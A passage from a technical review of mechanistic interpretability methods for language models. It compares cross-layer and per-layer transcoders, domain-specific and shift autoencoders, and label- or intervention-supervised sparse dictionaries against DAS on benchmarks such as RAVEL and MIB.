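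The paper finds signs of the same effect in language models. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma-2 2B, the first two layers of a public cross-layer transcoder accounted for nearly all of the contribution to the answer. With per-layer transcoders, the contribution built up steadily over the layers.

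In one case study, Gemma predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. The cross-layer graph suggests that the model has simply memorised the text. The per-layer graph also includes latents that promote present-tense verbs in lists. These were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering with them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The paper found no counterpart to these latents in the cross-layer graph.

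This doesn't settle which graph is right. The steering results show that the per-layer latents can affect the model, but the paper acknowledges that Gemma might use a shallow lookup here and that the intermediate step might be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders, which can also be unfaithful. Lookup tables may be less practical in a large model than in a toy network with 16 inputs, though.

### Replies to the argument

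One reader of the forum version objected that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and asked for a test with inputs other than 1 and −1. Lange, one of the paper's authors, agreed that such a test would be interesting but argued for a stricter standard, because two models could multiply every pair of numbers correctly with different procedures, and only one would explain the model under study.

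The comparison with DAS doesn't require choosing between these definitions. Interchange interventions create internal states that ordinary text doesn't produce, and a skipped step can cause wrong predictions on those states even if the dictionary handles every real input correctly.

Another reader thought the licence example might show just one missing latent. Lange replied that the loss encourages transcoders to miss latents in the middle layers, so more examples should turn up. Ameisen and colleagues had already acknowledged the general risk. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph shows latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another, but the cross-layer graph hides this. Ameisen and colleagues consider the simpler cross-layer graph worth the risk if interventions confirm the parts that matter.

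The paper's preferred remedy is to penalise the decoder vectors for each layer separately, so that the penalty for writing to 26 layers is about 26 times as large as for writing to one. A third reader had tried something similar on Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active latents were spread over the layers. The trial was informal and didn't test the circuits themselves, but it suggests that a different penalty may not be enough to remove the incentive.

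### Newer transcoder circuits

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 36 layers. All four had 32,768 latents per layer and learned to predict MLP outputs under squared error. They differed in the rule for choosing which latents to activate. The new method ranks the latents of all layers together and keeps the 360 highest for each token, whereas the simplest alternative keeps 10 in every layer. In the table, the replacement and completeness scores are averaged over 100 prompts, and the unexplained variance is averaged over layers on a held-out validation set.

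| How the transcoder chooses latents | Active latents | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 360 over all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Top 10 in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Top latents over all layers and a whole batch | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| JumpReLU thresholds | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |

The first two rows are a well-controlled comparison, and the new method does slightly better on every measure. In the simple chain with five steps, raising completeness from 0.894 to 0.902 would increase the replacement score from 0.57 to 0.60, so much of the improvement could come from small reductions in error. Some of it could also come from skipped steps. With the new method, layer 3 has nearly 14 latents and the last layer has fewer than one, so the last layer's output depends partly on latents from earlier layers.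 Zhuo and colleagues attribute this partly to the low penalty for writing to later layers, which also produces the shortcut.

The JumpReLU transcoder shows the weakness of these scores, because it has by far the largest reconstruction error but the second-highest replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the high score to its larger number of active latents. They report no interventions on the model alongside these scores, so it is unclear whether the more complete graphs are also more accurate.

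Interventions do support some circuits from per-layer transcoders. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Their circuits contained latents for the planned word. Setting these latents to zero made the models worse at producing "an". When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying these latents by five often corrected the error, while multiplying random latents did not help.

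The circuits also suggested that the planned word acts partly through other latents that promote "a" or "an". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other latents and repeated the intervention. The effects became much weaker, as expected from the circuits. This is stronger evidence for a mechanism than a high replacement score, because it tests one of the connections in the original model. However, there was almost no effect when the right answer was "a", and they didn't compare transcoders with SAEs or neurons.

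### What the comparisons have controlled for

The comparison between cross-layer and per-layer transcoders is reasonably controlled and uses an equal number of latents. Zhuo and colleagues' comparison isolates the rule for choosing latents. Both kinds of transcoder learn from squared error, so neither comparison tests output loss. The greater-than experiment compares transcoder latents only with neurons. The only test of end-to-end training is the verb test, which was inconclusive and looked at single layers. There are no known circuit comparisons for the short fine-tune, Jacobian SAEs, gradient-based selection or description length.

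A direct test would train dictionaries at every layer of one model with the same width, L0 and data, and change only the objective. It would then run Marks and colleagues' tests on the resulting circuits, with and without error nodes. If output loss helps, the circuits should lose less faithfulness when the error nodes are removed. The test would also need to change individual latents in the original model and check that the effects match the connections in the circuit, because a dictionary that had learned a shortcut could pass Marks and colleagues' tests but fail this check.

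## Does training on the task's own data help?

A dictionary trained on text from one domain reconstructs that domain better, and in one experiment it also made an unwanted concept easier to remove. There is much less evidence that such a dictionary isolates variables better. On RAVEL, Huang and colleagues compared DAS with an SAE they had trained on sentences about the relevant entities, and the SAE still scored no better than an intervention that does nothing.

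### How a general dictionary divides its latents

If a feature has strength $a$ on a share $p$ of tokens, giving it a latent lowers the average squared error by about $pa^2$. Suppose a feature for quotation marks appears on 2% of tokens with a strength of 3, and a feature for cities in Japan appears on 0.01% with a strength of 10. A latent for quotation marks lowers the error by $0.02 \times 9 = 0.18$, and one for Japan lowers it by $0.0001 \times 100 = 0.01$, so a dictionary with room for one of them will learn the quotation marks. On texts about cities, the Japan feature might appear on 2% of tokens. Its latent would then lower the error by 2, and the dictionary would learn it instead.

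Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, measured this effect on synthetic data. They made ten groups of 80 features, with some groups much more common than others, and trained TopK SAEs with only 80 latents. The number of latents that went to group $i$, which had frequency $p_i$, was roughly

$$D_i = D\,\frac{p_i^{1.4}}{\sum_j p_j^{1.4}},$$

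where $D$ is the size of the dictionary. An exponent of 1 would mean that each group gets latents in proportion to its frequency. With 1.4, rare groups get even fewer.

For example, if a dictionary's 16,000 latents were allocated in proportion to the training text, a topic that makes up 0.1% of the text would get 16. If 99 other topics share the rest of the text equally, the formula gives that topic only about 6, far too few for each of 200 countries to have its own latent. These numbers are only illustrative, because real topics share features such as grammar.

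Widening the dictionary helps, but slowly. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) cite an Anthropic dictionary with 34 million latents that covered only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all. Rare latents are also less reproducible. Song and colleagues matched the latents of TopK SAEs trained from different random seeds on Pythia-160M. The average cosine similarity was 0.96 for the most frequently active latents and 0.51 for the rarest.

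### A dictionary for medical text

O'Neill and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs on 195,000 medical questions and answers, about 50 million tokens. The activations came from layer 20 of Gemma-2 2B and 9B, and the dictionaries had between 16,000 and a million latents. The medical SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance on medical text than Gemma Scope SAEs of similar size and sparsity, and preserved more of the model's next-token performance.

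The medical SAEs' remaining errors were also harder to predict with a linear function of the activation vector than Gemma Scope's. When a dictionary's error can be predicted this way, the dictionary has probably missed some directions that it could have represented, so the result suggests that the medical SAEs missed fewer of them. But the part of the activation that neither the dictionary nor a linear correction could explain was larger for the medical SAEs. O'Neill and colleagues describe this part as smaller, which doesn't fit their definition of the measure as a share of the activation's total variance.

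Some of the improvement may come from the format of the text. Every example follows the same template of question, options, answer and explanation, which the medical SAEs were trained on throughout. The interpretability test also ran on 49 million tokens from the same collection, so it must have reused most of the training text. None of the reported tests swaps or removes latents. The paper claims better steering in its discussion but gives no steering results.

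### Rare concepts and a classifier of professions

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, earlier proposed a way to specialise an existing SAE with very little data from the domain. They began with 9,200 tokens from physics papers, retrieved 13.9 million similar tokens from a general web collection, and fine-tuned a general SAE for Gemma 2B on them. At equal L0, the specialised SAE damaged the model's predictions on physics papers less than an SAE fine-tuned on the whole collection did. Its latents also promoted a larger share of the rare words in those papers.

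Specialising on a domain still favours what is common within it. Muhamed and colleagues therefore tried replacing the average loss over $N$ tokens with

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{1}{t}\,\ln\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t\mathcal{L}_i}\Big),$$

which gives more weight to the tokens that the dictionary reconstructs worst. For two tokens with losses of 1 and 3, the ordinary average is 2. The new loss is 2.43 with $t = 1$ and 2.93 with $t = 10$, so it approaches the larger of the two. This made the latents cover more rare words and made their descriptions more predictive, whereas specialising alone had not improved the descriptions. However, Muhamed and colleagues say that the new loss gains coverage at the expense of fine control over single concepts, which is what RAVEL tests.

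Their most relevant experiment used the ordinary loss and the gender-biased classifier of professions from Marks and colleagues' circuit experiments. They specialised the SAEs for Pythia-70M on 8 million tokens, retrieved using only five biographies as examples, and removed the latents that contributed most to the bias. They repeated the experiment with a dictionary cut from 32,768 latents to 4,096. The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy among male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

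| Dictionary | Profession accuracy | Worst group | Worst group after retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 88.5 | 76.0 | 89.0 |
| Specialised | 90.2 | 88.5 | 89.5 |
| General, cut to 4,096 | 80.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |
| Specialised, cut to 4,096 | 89.6 | 78.8 | 88.5 |

The results for the small dictionary fit the capacity argument well, since what the latents represent matters a great deal when there are few of them. Specialising helps much less with the full dictionary, and the difference almost disappears after retraining. The experiment used labels from balanced data to choose how many latents to remove, so the procedure had more supervision than the five biographies alone provided.

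### The cost in generality

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, measured what a general SAE forgets when fine-tuned on a new domain. They fine-tuned an SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B on a billion tokens of United Nations debates and compared this with methods that add 1,024 new latents without changing the existing ones.

| Method | Variance explained, debates | Variance explained, general text | L0, general text |
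|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.695 | 0.719 | 50 |
| Fine-tuning every latent | 0.850 | 0.515 | 81 |
| New latents trained on the old SAE's error | 0.774 | 0.719 | 50 |
| New latents, randomly initialised | 0.774 | 0.716 | 52 |

Fine-tuning every latent gave by far the best reconstruction of the debates, but the dictionary then reconstructed much less of general text and used more latents on it. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found both problems when ordinary SAEs process unfamiliar inputs.

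The third method trains a second, smaller SAE to predict the first one's error $x - \hat{x}$ on the new domain, and adds its output to $\hat{x}$. This avoids almost all of the forgetting, as does adding new latents. Either method could help an SAE on MIB, where information in the error stays with the base input during a swap. If the error contained part of a city's country, new latents could make that part available for swapping. But they could not separate country from continent in the old latents, because those don't change.

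Overfitting can also occur within a domain. When Muhamed and colleagues trained repeatedly on their small physics sample, the SAE did better on physics papers but worse on physics instructions, probably because it had learned the papers' format. A dictionary trained for one task should therefore be tested on prompts with new templates and new entities, as in RAVEL.

### Training on differences between inputs

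Instead of choosing a narrower set of texts, one can train on pairs of texts and encode only what changes between them. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, give the example of "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". The description, colour and texture change, while the shape and the object stay the same. If $h$ and $\tilde{h}$ are the model's activation vectors for the two texts, the autoencoder computes

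$$\delta = \tilde{h} - h, \qquad c = W_e(\delta - b_d) + b_e, \qquad \hat{\delta} = W_d\,c + b_d,$$

and training solves

$$\min\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \delta - \hat{\delta} \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert c \rVert_0 \le \beta .$$

The constraint limits the average number of nonzero entries in $c$, so the autoencoder has to reconstruct each difference from few concept changes. In practice, Joshi and colleagues limit the sum of the entries' absolute values instead. The encoder has no ReLU, because a concept can change in either direction.

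Subtraction removes everything the two texts share. If the model represents concepts linearly, then $\delta = A_V c_V$, where $V$ is the set of concepts that change in at least some pairs and the columns of $A_V$ are their directions. Joshi and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the optimal autoencoder recovers these directions up to their order and scale. Each latent then corresponds to exactly one varying concept. The assumptions are:

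- The directions in $A_V$ are linearly independent, so there can't be more varying concepts than coordinates (2,304 in Gemma-2 2B).
- The changes across all pairs span every combination of the varying concepts.
- For any two varying concepts, some pairs change the first but not the second, and others do the reverse.
- The sizes of the changes have a continuous distribution.

Nobody has to label which concepts changed in a pair. All but one of the varying concepts can even change every time, as long as the unchanged concept differs from pair to pair.

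But facts about cities violate these assumptions. Replacing Paris with Berlin changes the country but not the continent, and no ordinary pair of cities differs only in continent. Suppose half the pairs change only the country, with a difference of $(1,0)$, and half change both attributes, with a difference of $(1,1)$. With separate latents for country and continent, an average of 1.5 latents change per pair. With latents along $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, only one changes, so sparsity favours this second set, but neither of its latents changes the continent alone. The proof therefore offers no guarantee for one of RAVEL's main tests.

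Joshi and colleagues tested the method on the final layer of Gemma-2 2B. The table shows how strongly the best-matching latents correlate with labelled concepts, where 1 is perfect. They trained the TopK SAE themselves, and the linear probe learned from the labels.

| Data | Shift autoencoder | Gemma Scope | TopK SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, language changes | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
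| Words, two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.97 |

The large improvement on correlated concepts is expected from the theory, but it comes from artificial word lists. On the four realistic datasets the improvement is smaller, and the probe scores higher on all of them. For biographies, the shift autoencoder's score also varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 0.21). The TopK SAE scores below Gemma Scope throughout, so the improvement isn't explained by training a small SAE from scratch on narrow data. The shift autoencoder probably does well because it encodes differences.

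The steering tests add a learned direction to an activation vector and measure how close the result is to the vector for the changed text. The shift autoencoder came closest when several concepts changed at once or were correlated. A direction for translating English into French, learned from words about occupations, also worked on household objects, where SAE directions did no better than simple baselines. In generated text, a gender direction produced female pronouns at a lower strength than a Gemma Scope latent did, although Joshi and colleagues used gender labels to find it. They didn't run an isolation test to check whether other facts in the text stayed the same, and their main comparisons don't include DAS.

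### How much supervision is in the data?

None of these methods uses labels in its loss, but the choice of training data can contain a lot of information about the variable a researcher hopes to find.

| Choice of data | Example with cities | What it tells the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| One domain | Sentences that mention a city | Which topic matters |
| Pairs of inputs | The same sentence about two cities | Which properties can change, and which to ignore |
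| Pairs that differ in one variable | Berlin and Vienna, for country | Which change belongs to the variable |

Berlin and Vienna share a continent and a language, so the difference between their activations fairly directly reflects a change in country, though their latitudes also differ. Averaging the differences over many such pairs gives a direction for country, as in difference-in-means, and leaves little for an unsupervised dictionary to learn. A method that needs pairs differing only in country should therefore count as supervised for that variable, even if its loss contains only reconstruction error. DAS uses even more information, because each of its pairs comes with the answer the model should give after the swap.

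### Task-trained dictionaries against supervised ones

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) compared SAEs trained on general web text with SAEs trained on the prompts of a single task. In this task, GPT-2 small had to name the person who receives something, as in MIB's sentence about Mary and John. The relevant variables are the two names and their order. A third, supervised dictionary had features computed from labels for these variables.

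To edit a variable, the experimenters took a second prompt that differed only in that variable and looked for the smallest set of latents to remove from the first activation and add from the second. They could choose different latents for each prompt, which made the test easier for SAEs than MIB's fixed mask. The task-trained SAEs needed fewer changes than the general ones, but both did worse than the supervised dictionary. In a later test on the same task, *SAGE* (2024) found that even 16 latent changes often failed to control the repeated name or the order when using general SAEs with 32,000 or 128,000 latents. The supervised features succeeded more than 90% of the time.

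Makelov and colleagues found that an SAE trained on task data still tends to learn only the larger of two relevant variables, even if they differ only slightly in magnitude. The saving $pa^2$ could explain this. Training on the task raises $p$ for both variables, but the one with the larger $a$ still gives the larger saving, whether or not the model relies on it more. The SAEs also split variables with only two values into many latents that were hard to interpret.

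We can't calculate gap closure from these results because the supervised dictionary here isn't DAS. RAVEL does include DAS. For each entity type, Huang and colleagues trained an SAE on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences that mention one of the training entities, yet it scored well below multi-task DAS. They didn't test a general SAE, so the choice of data may have helped even though the SAE still did badly.

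Shafran and colleagues' mixtures, trained on MIB's own prompts, gave the most encouraging result for task data, but nobody has reported the same test with mixtures trained on general text. To measure the effect of the data alone, one would train the same SAE separately on general text, on sentences about cities and on the task's prompts, then run mask selection and DAS on cities that none of the methods had seen.

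## What happens when labels or interventions enter the training loss?

Labels can make a chosen latent track a chosen concept, and steering with that latent then tends to work slightly better than steering with an unlabelled one. But in several published methods, the labels affect only which inputs activate the latent, and what the latent adds to the model's activations still depends on the reconstruction loss. Training on interchange interventions would affect both. A limited search found no sparse dictionary trained this way, so this report has no score to compare with DAS.

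### Labels for a few latents

The lightest form of supervision uses labels for a single latent. In *SCAR*, Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) reserved one latent for a concept such as toxicity and added a cross-entropy term to the reconstruction loss, which trains the latent to be active on toxic text and inactive on other text. They used the latent to detect toxicity and make a language model's output less toxic. They also tried it on ToxicChat, which tests whether it works on a new dataset but not whether the training helps with a new concept.

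Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, extended the method to many concepts and called the result a guided SAE (G-SAE). With $c$ labelled latents, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\lVert x-\hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\lVert x \rVert_2^2} - \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\big[\,y_i \ln f_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-f_i)\,\big],$$

where $f_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, squeezed between 0 and 1, and $y_i$ is 1 if the token has concept $i$. If only the whole text has a label, every token in it gets that label.

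Härle and colleagues trained G-SAEs on Llama-3 8B for toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information, such as names and phone numbers. The dictionaries had 24,576 latents and kept 2,048 active, far more than most SAEs do. The table shows the percentage of the time that one latent correctly detects a concept; guessing would score 50%. The last column is calculated from the drop in accuracy they report after excluding the best latent.

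| Concept | Standard SAE, best latent | G-SAE, labelled latent | G-SAE, next-best latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 69 | 78 | 71 |
| Shakespearean style | 69 | 89 | 72 |
| Private information | 71 | 91 | 72 |

On average, the standard SAE needed 41 latents to match the labelled latent in a G-SAE. But the next-best latent in a G-SAE detects the concept about as well as the best latent in a standard SAE. The labels seem to add a good detector without removing the concept from the other latents. Some of the other latents' accuracy comes from related properties. For Shakespearean style, one of them is active on words like "shall".

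A more basic limitation of the label term is that it contains only $f_i$, so its gradient reaches the encoder but not the decoder. The latent's decoder direction therefore comes entirely from the reconstruction loss. If other latents already reconstruct the toxic part of the activation, the labelled latent can detect toxicity perfectly but add almost nothing to the reconstruction, and swapping it would have almost no effect.

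The steering results don't rule this out, because Härle and colleagues stretch each decoder direction to the length of the activation vector before adding a multiple of it. Even a tiny contribution would become a large one. Their success score averages a measure of the concept with a rating of the language. For reducing toxicity, the score was 0.98 for the G-SAE, 0.95 for a standard SAE, 0.97 for the difference between average activations and 0.89 without steering. The G-SAE's lead was larger for removing private information, where it scored 0.53, against 0.47 for the standard SAE and 0.42 for the difference between averages.

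The same loss can also fine-tune an existing SAE. For the concept of private information, this raised the best latent's accuracy from 64% to 76%, but the share of the model's next-token performance that the dictionary preserved fell from 99.1% to 89.7%. For the other two concepts, that share fell by only about 1.5 percentage points.

### Labels for the whole dictionary

El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, label every concept in the input, so that training doesn't have to discover any. They worked with Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator, and reconstructed the embedding that it computes from a text prompt. Each concept, such as "blond hair" or "on horseback", has its own block of ten latents. If a prompt lacks the concept, its block is zero. Otherwise the block holds learned values, which are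 the same for every prompt with that concept. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert X - W\sigma(Y) \rVert_2,$$

where the columns of $X$ are the embeddings, $Y$ holds the latents, $W$ is the decoder and $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU. The labels fix which latents are active, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty, and this version has no encoder.

Since a block always holds the same values, concept $k$ always adds the same vector $v_k = W_k\,\sigma(y_k)$ to the reconstruction, where $W_k$ is the part of the decoder for that block. The reconstruction is the sum of $v_k$ over the concepts in the prompt. Training therefore amounts to a linear regression of the embeddings on a list of the concepts present, and ten latents per concept can express no more than one latent could.

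El Harzli and colleagues trained on about 1,500 prompts, then changed brown hair to blond by replacing one block with another. The characters had blue eyes and appeared in settings where the training prompts had never combined blue eyes with blond hair. They looked at more than 50 images, and the hair colour was right in all of them. But other parts of the image sometimes changed too, and the researchers note that hair colour may be an easy case. Nobody measured how well the other concepts were preserved, which an isolation score would show.

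The supervised dictionary of Makelov and colleagues is also additive, and they tested it much more thoroughly. In their task, GPT-2 small has to name the person who receives something, and each sentence has three attributes: the name that should come next (Mary, for example), the repeated name (John) and the order of the two. The direction for the value $v$ of an attribute $a$ is the average activation over all prompts with that value, minus the overall average:

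$$u_{a=v} = \mathbb{E}\big[x \mid a = v\big] - \mathbb{E}[x].$$

The reconstruction is the overall average plus three of these directions, one per attribute. Changing Mary to Anna means subtracting the direction for Mary and adding the one for Anna. The paper computed such dictionaries for the attention heads that earlier research had found to contribute most to performance on this task, and compared them with SAEs trained either on the task's prompts or on general web text.

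| Test | Supervised | SAE, task prompts | SAE, web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation: does the model still do the task with the reconstruction? | Very well, with three active directions | Clearly worse, but usable | Worse again |
| Control: can a few changes edit an attribute? | Yes, one direction replaced | The order of the names, and to a small extent the next name | Often needs 32 or more changes |
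| Interpretability: do latents match attributes? | By construction | Many do | Some do, with similar meanings |

The supervised edits gave the same next token as swapping in the whole activation from a suitable second prompt at least 80% of the time. For the repeated name, the predictions often agreed without any edit, so the agreement there is weaker evidence that the edits worked.

Makelov and colleagues also trained SAEs on the task's prompts with decoder directions frozen at random values. In the control test, these did about as well as the SAEs trained on web text, even though the web-text SAEs had many interpretable latents. So a latent can match an attribute closely without giving much control over it. Their SAEs weren't exhaustively tuned, and better training might have helped.

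The supervised directions also helped explain why SAEs trained on the task tend to learn only the larger of two variables. In one attention head, the next name is the larger variable, but removing either name has a similar effect on the model's preference for the right answer. When the experimenters shrank the directions for the next name, SAEs trained on the altered activations learned more latents for the repeated name. This is good evidence that size, not causal importance, determined which name the SAEs learned.

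Averages work here because the three attributes are statistically independent. The average over all sentences with "Mary" includes every repeated name and both orders in their usual proportions, so the effects of those two attributes cancel. Makelov and colleagues recommend regression for attributes that aren't independent, but it can't separate a country from its continent, because adding any vector to the direction for "Asia" and subtracting it from the direction for every Asian country leaves all reconstructions unchanged. Labels for what the input contains therefore can't determine which part of the activation the model uses when someone asks about the continent, so finding that part requires an intervention.

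### Adding interventions to the loss

The natural way to combine an SAE with DAS is to keep the SAE's loss on general text and add an interchange loss on a small labelled set. Each labelled example has a base prompt $b$, a source prompt $s$, a variable $v$ to swap and the answer $y$ that the model should then give. The joint loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\lVert x-\hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1\Big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(b,s,v,y)}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(\mathcal{M}_{x_b \leftarrow h^{*}}(b),\, y\big)\Big],$$

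$$h^{*} = x_b + W_{\text{dec}}\big(m_v \odot (z_s - z_b)\big).$$

Here $m_v$ marks the latents reserved for variable $v$, CE is cross-entropy, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the interventions. Geiger and colleagues define DAS for several variables at once, each with its own subspace. Here, each variable's reserved latents would play the role of its subspace.

The reconstruction term makes the dictionary cover the whole activation, including everything that has no label, and the sparsity term makes it do so with few active latents. The interchange term makes the reserved latents encode only their variable, provided that the answer should stay the same after the interchange in some of the labelled examples.

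These terms can conflict. In the earlier example, the vector has one coordinate for country and one for continent, with Paris at $(-1,-1)$ and Tokyo at $(1,1)$. With a bias of $(-1,-1)$, a single latent along the diagonal reconstructs both cities perfectly. If decoder directions have length 1, its activation on Tokyo is $2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83$. Separate latents for country and continent each need an activation of 2, which raises the sparsity penalty on Tokyo from $2.83\lambda$ to $4\lambda$. The merged latent would therefore give an ordinary SAE a lower loss. But swapping that latent to change the country also turns "Europe" into "Asia", so with a large enough $\gamma$, the separate latents would have the lower total loss.

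The correction reaches the decoder through the frozen later layers. Let $g$ be the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to $h^{*}$. For one labelled pair, the gradient for the decoder direction $w_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial w_i} = m_{v,i}\,(z_{s,i} - z_{b,i})\,g .$$

Suppose the merged latent is reserved for country. When the base prompt is about the continent, moving $h^{*}$ towards Asia raises the loss, so gradient descent shrinks the continent part of $w_i$. Training on prompts about the country preserves the country part. As $w_i$ comes to represent only the country, the reconstruction of Tokyo loses the continent, and the reconstruction term trains another latent to represent it.

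Under the formula, a latent gets no gradient from the pair if it is outside the reserved group or has the same activation on both prompts, including when it is inactive on both. The encoder receives a gradient of $m_{v,i}\,(w_i \cdot g)$ through the source's activation and its negative through the base's, but ReLU blocks the gradient wherever the latent is inactive. A reserved latent that never activates on the labelled prompts would therefore have to become active through the other loss terms before the pairs can train it.

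Mask selection, which Chaudhary and Geiger applied to already trained SAEs, uses the same interchange loss but trains only the mask, so each direction $w_i$ stays fixed. The gradient for each mask entry, before applying the sigmoid's derivative, is $(z_{s,i} - z_{b,i})(w_i \cdot g)$, which indicates whether swapping latent $i$ would lower the loss.

Training on the joint loss shouldn't take very much compute, because only the labelled pairs have to pass through the later layers, whereas end-to-end training runs all of the text through them.

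### The nearest published system

*HyperDAS* (2025) trains on an interchange loss, using RAVEL's prompts. Like DAS, it learns a low-rank subspace rather than a sparse dictionary. The sparsity term in its loss discourages it from matching one token in the source prompt with several in the base prompt.

The closest dictionary is the one that Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, trained on GPT-2. They first fine-tuned the model on invented biographies of 1,000 people, so that it could answer questions about six relations, such as a person's birth date, university or employer. The dictionary has 10,000 ordinary latents and one reserved "slot" for each relation. After ordinary SAE training, a second stage adds three terms:

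$$\lambda_{\text{align}}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(z_{\text{slots}}),\, r\big) + \lambda_{\perp}\,\lVert \mathrm{corr}(z_{\text{slots}}, z_{\text{rest}}) \rVert_F^2 + \lambda_{\text{val}}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(V(z_{\text{slots}})),\, a\big).$$

The first term rewards activating the slot for the relation $r$ in the question. The second penalises correlations between the slots and the ordinary latents. The third trains a small network $V$ to predict the answer $a$ from the slots alone. That network is separate from GPT-2, so none of the terms depends on what GPT-2 does with the dictionary's output.

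To test the slots, Yang and colleagues added a multiple $\alpha$ of another slot's decoder direction to the activation. A swap succeeds if, for example, the model answers a question about someone's birth date with the name of that person's university. At layer 6, swaps succeeded 54% of the time with $\alpha = 1$, 85% with $\alpha = 2$ and 23% with $\alpha = 10$. (The abstract gives 94.8%, which doesn't match the main results.) In three-quarters of the failures at $\alpha = 2$, the model still gave an answer of the right kind, such as the wrong university.

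They also removed each term in turn. Slot accuracy is the share of questions with unfamiliar wording for which the correct slot is the most active. Chance is about 17%. Swap success is measured at the best $\alpha$ for each version.

| Term removed | Slot accuracy (%) | Swap success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2 | 84.7 |
| Relation labels | 16.7 | 5.3 |
| Decorrelation | 68.9 | 4.6 |
| Answer prediction | 17.2 | 72.0 |

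Without decorrelation, the slots still identified the relation fairly well, but adding their decoder directions had almost no effect. We would expect this if the ordinary latents already reconstructed the relation and left little for the slots to contribute. Decorrelation makes it harder for the ordinary latents to do that, so it indirectly trains the slots' decoder directions, which an interchange loss would train directly.

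Without answer prediction, slot accuracy fell to chance even though the relation labels were still in the loss, which is hard to explain. Swaps then worked only with $\alpha = 100$, compared with $\alpha = 2$ for the full version.

A related experiment suggests that training with a joint loss should also start from an ordinary SAE. When Yang and colleagues skipped the unsupervised stage, slot accuracy hardly changed, but reconstruction error was 61% higher and the sparsity penalty was about 13 times as large.

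In a harder task that combined two relations, the slots had about four times the swap success of a standard SAE and also outperformed directions from a linear probe. The main comparisons don't include DAS, which would be a natural addition because it could be trained to locate the relation in the question, using pairs of questions as base and source. The swap test also has no counterpart to RAVEL's isolation score, since it never requires an answer to stay the same.

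### Variables that the labels leave out

A dictionary's high score on country is weak evidence about what unsupervised learning can find if the dictionary was trained on country labels. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their one-to-one match between slots and relations comes from the training and may not reflect how the model represents the relations.

A dictionary trained on the joint loss could even contain the DAS solution. For any direction $u$ of length 1, two latents with encoder and decoder directions $u$ and $-u$ together give

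$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot x)\,u + \mathrm{ReLU}(-u \cdot x)(-u) = (u \cdot x)\,u ,$$

which is exactly the part of $x$ along $u$. Reserving such a pair for each dimension of the DAS subspace reproduces the DAS swap. For the 288 dimensions that MIB uses in Gemma-2 2B, this takes 576 latents, about half of them active on every token. Matching DAS would then show that the optimiser had found a known solution at a high cost in sparsity.

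A more informative test trains on labels for some variables and measures isolation on others. RAVEL suits this because it has five types of entity, so one could put interventions on cities into the loss and then run mask selection and DAS on Nobel laureates. Holding out a single attribute of cities is riskier, because country largely determines continent and language, and because the prompts used to check whether a country swap also changes the continent already contain continent labels. A held-out attribute therefore has to be excluded from these prompts too.

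The comparison needs a dictionary trained on the same text with $\gamma = 0$, since labelled prompts are also task data and could help even without their labels. The mask for the new variables should exclude the reserved latents, so that the test measures whether the rest of the dictionary improved. There is no strong reason to expect a large improvement, because the interchange gradient doesn't reach the other latents directly. It affects them only when they learn to reconstruct what the reserved latents no longer do.

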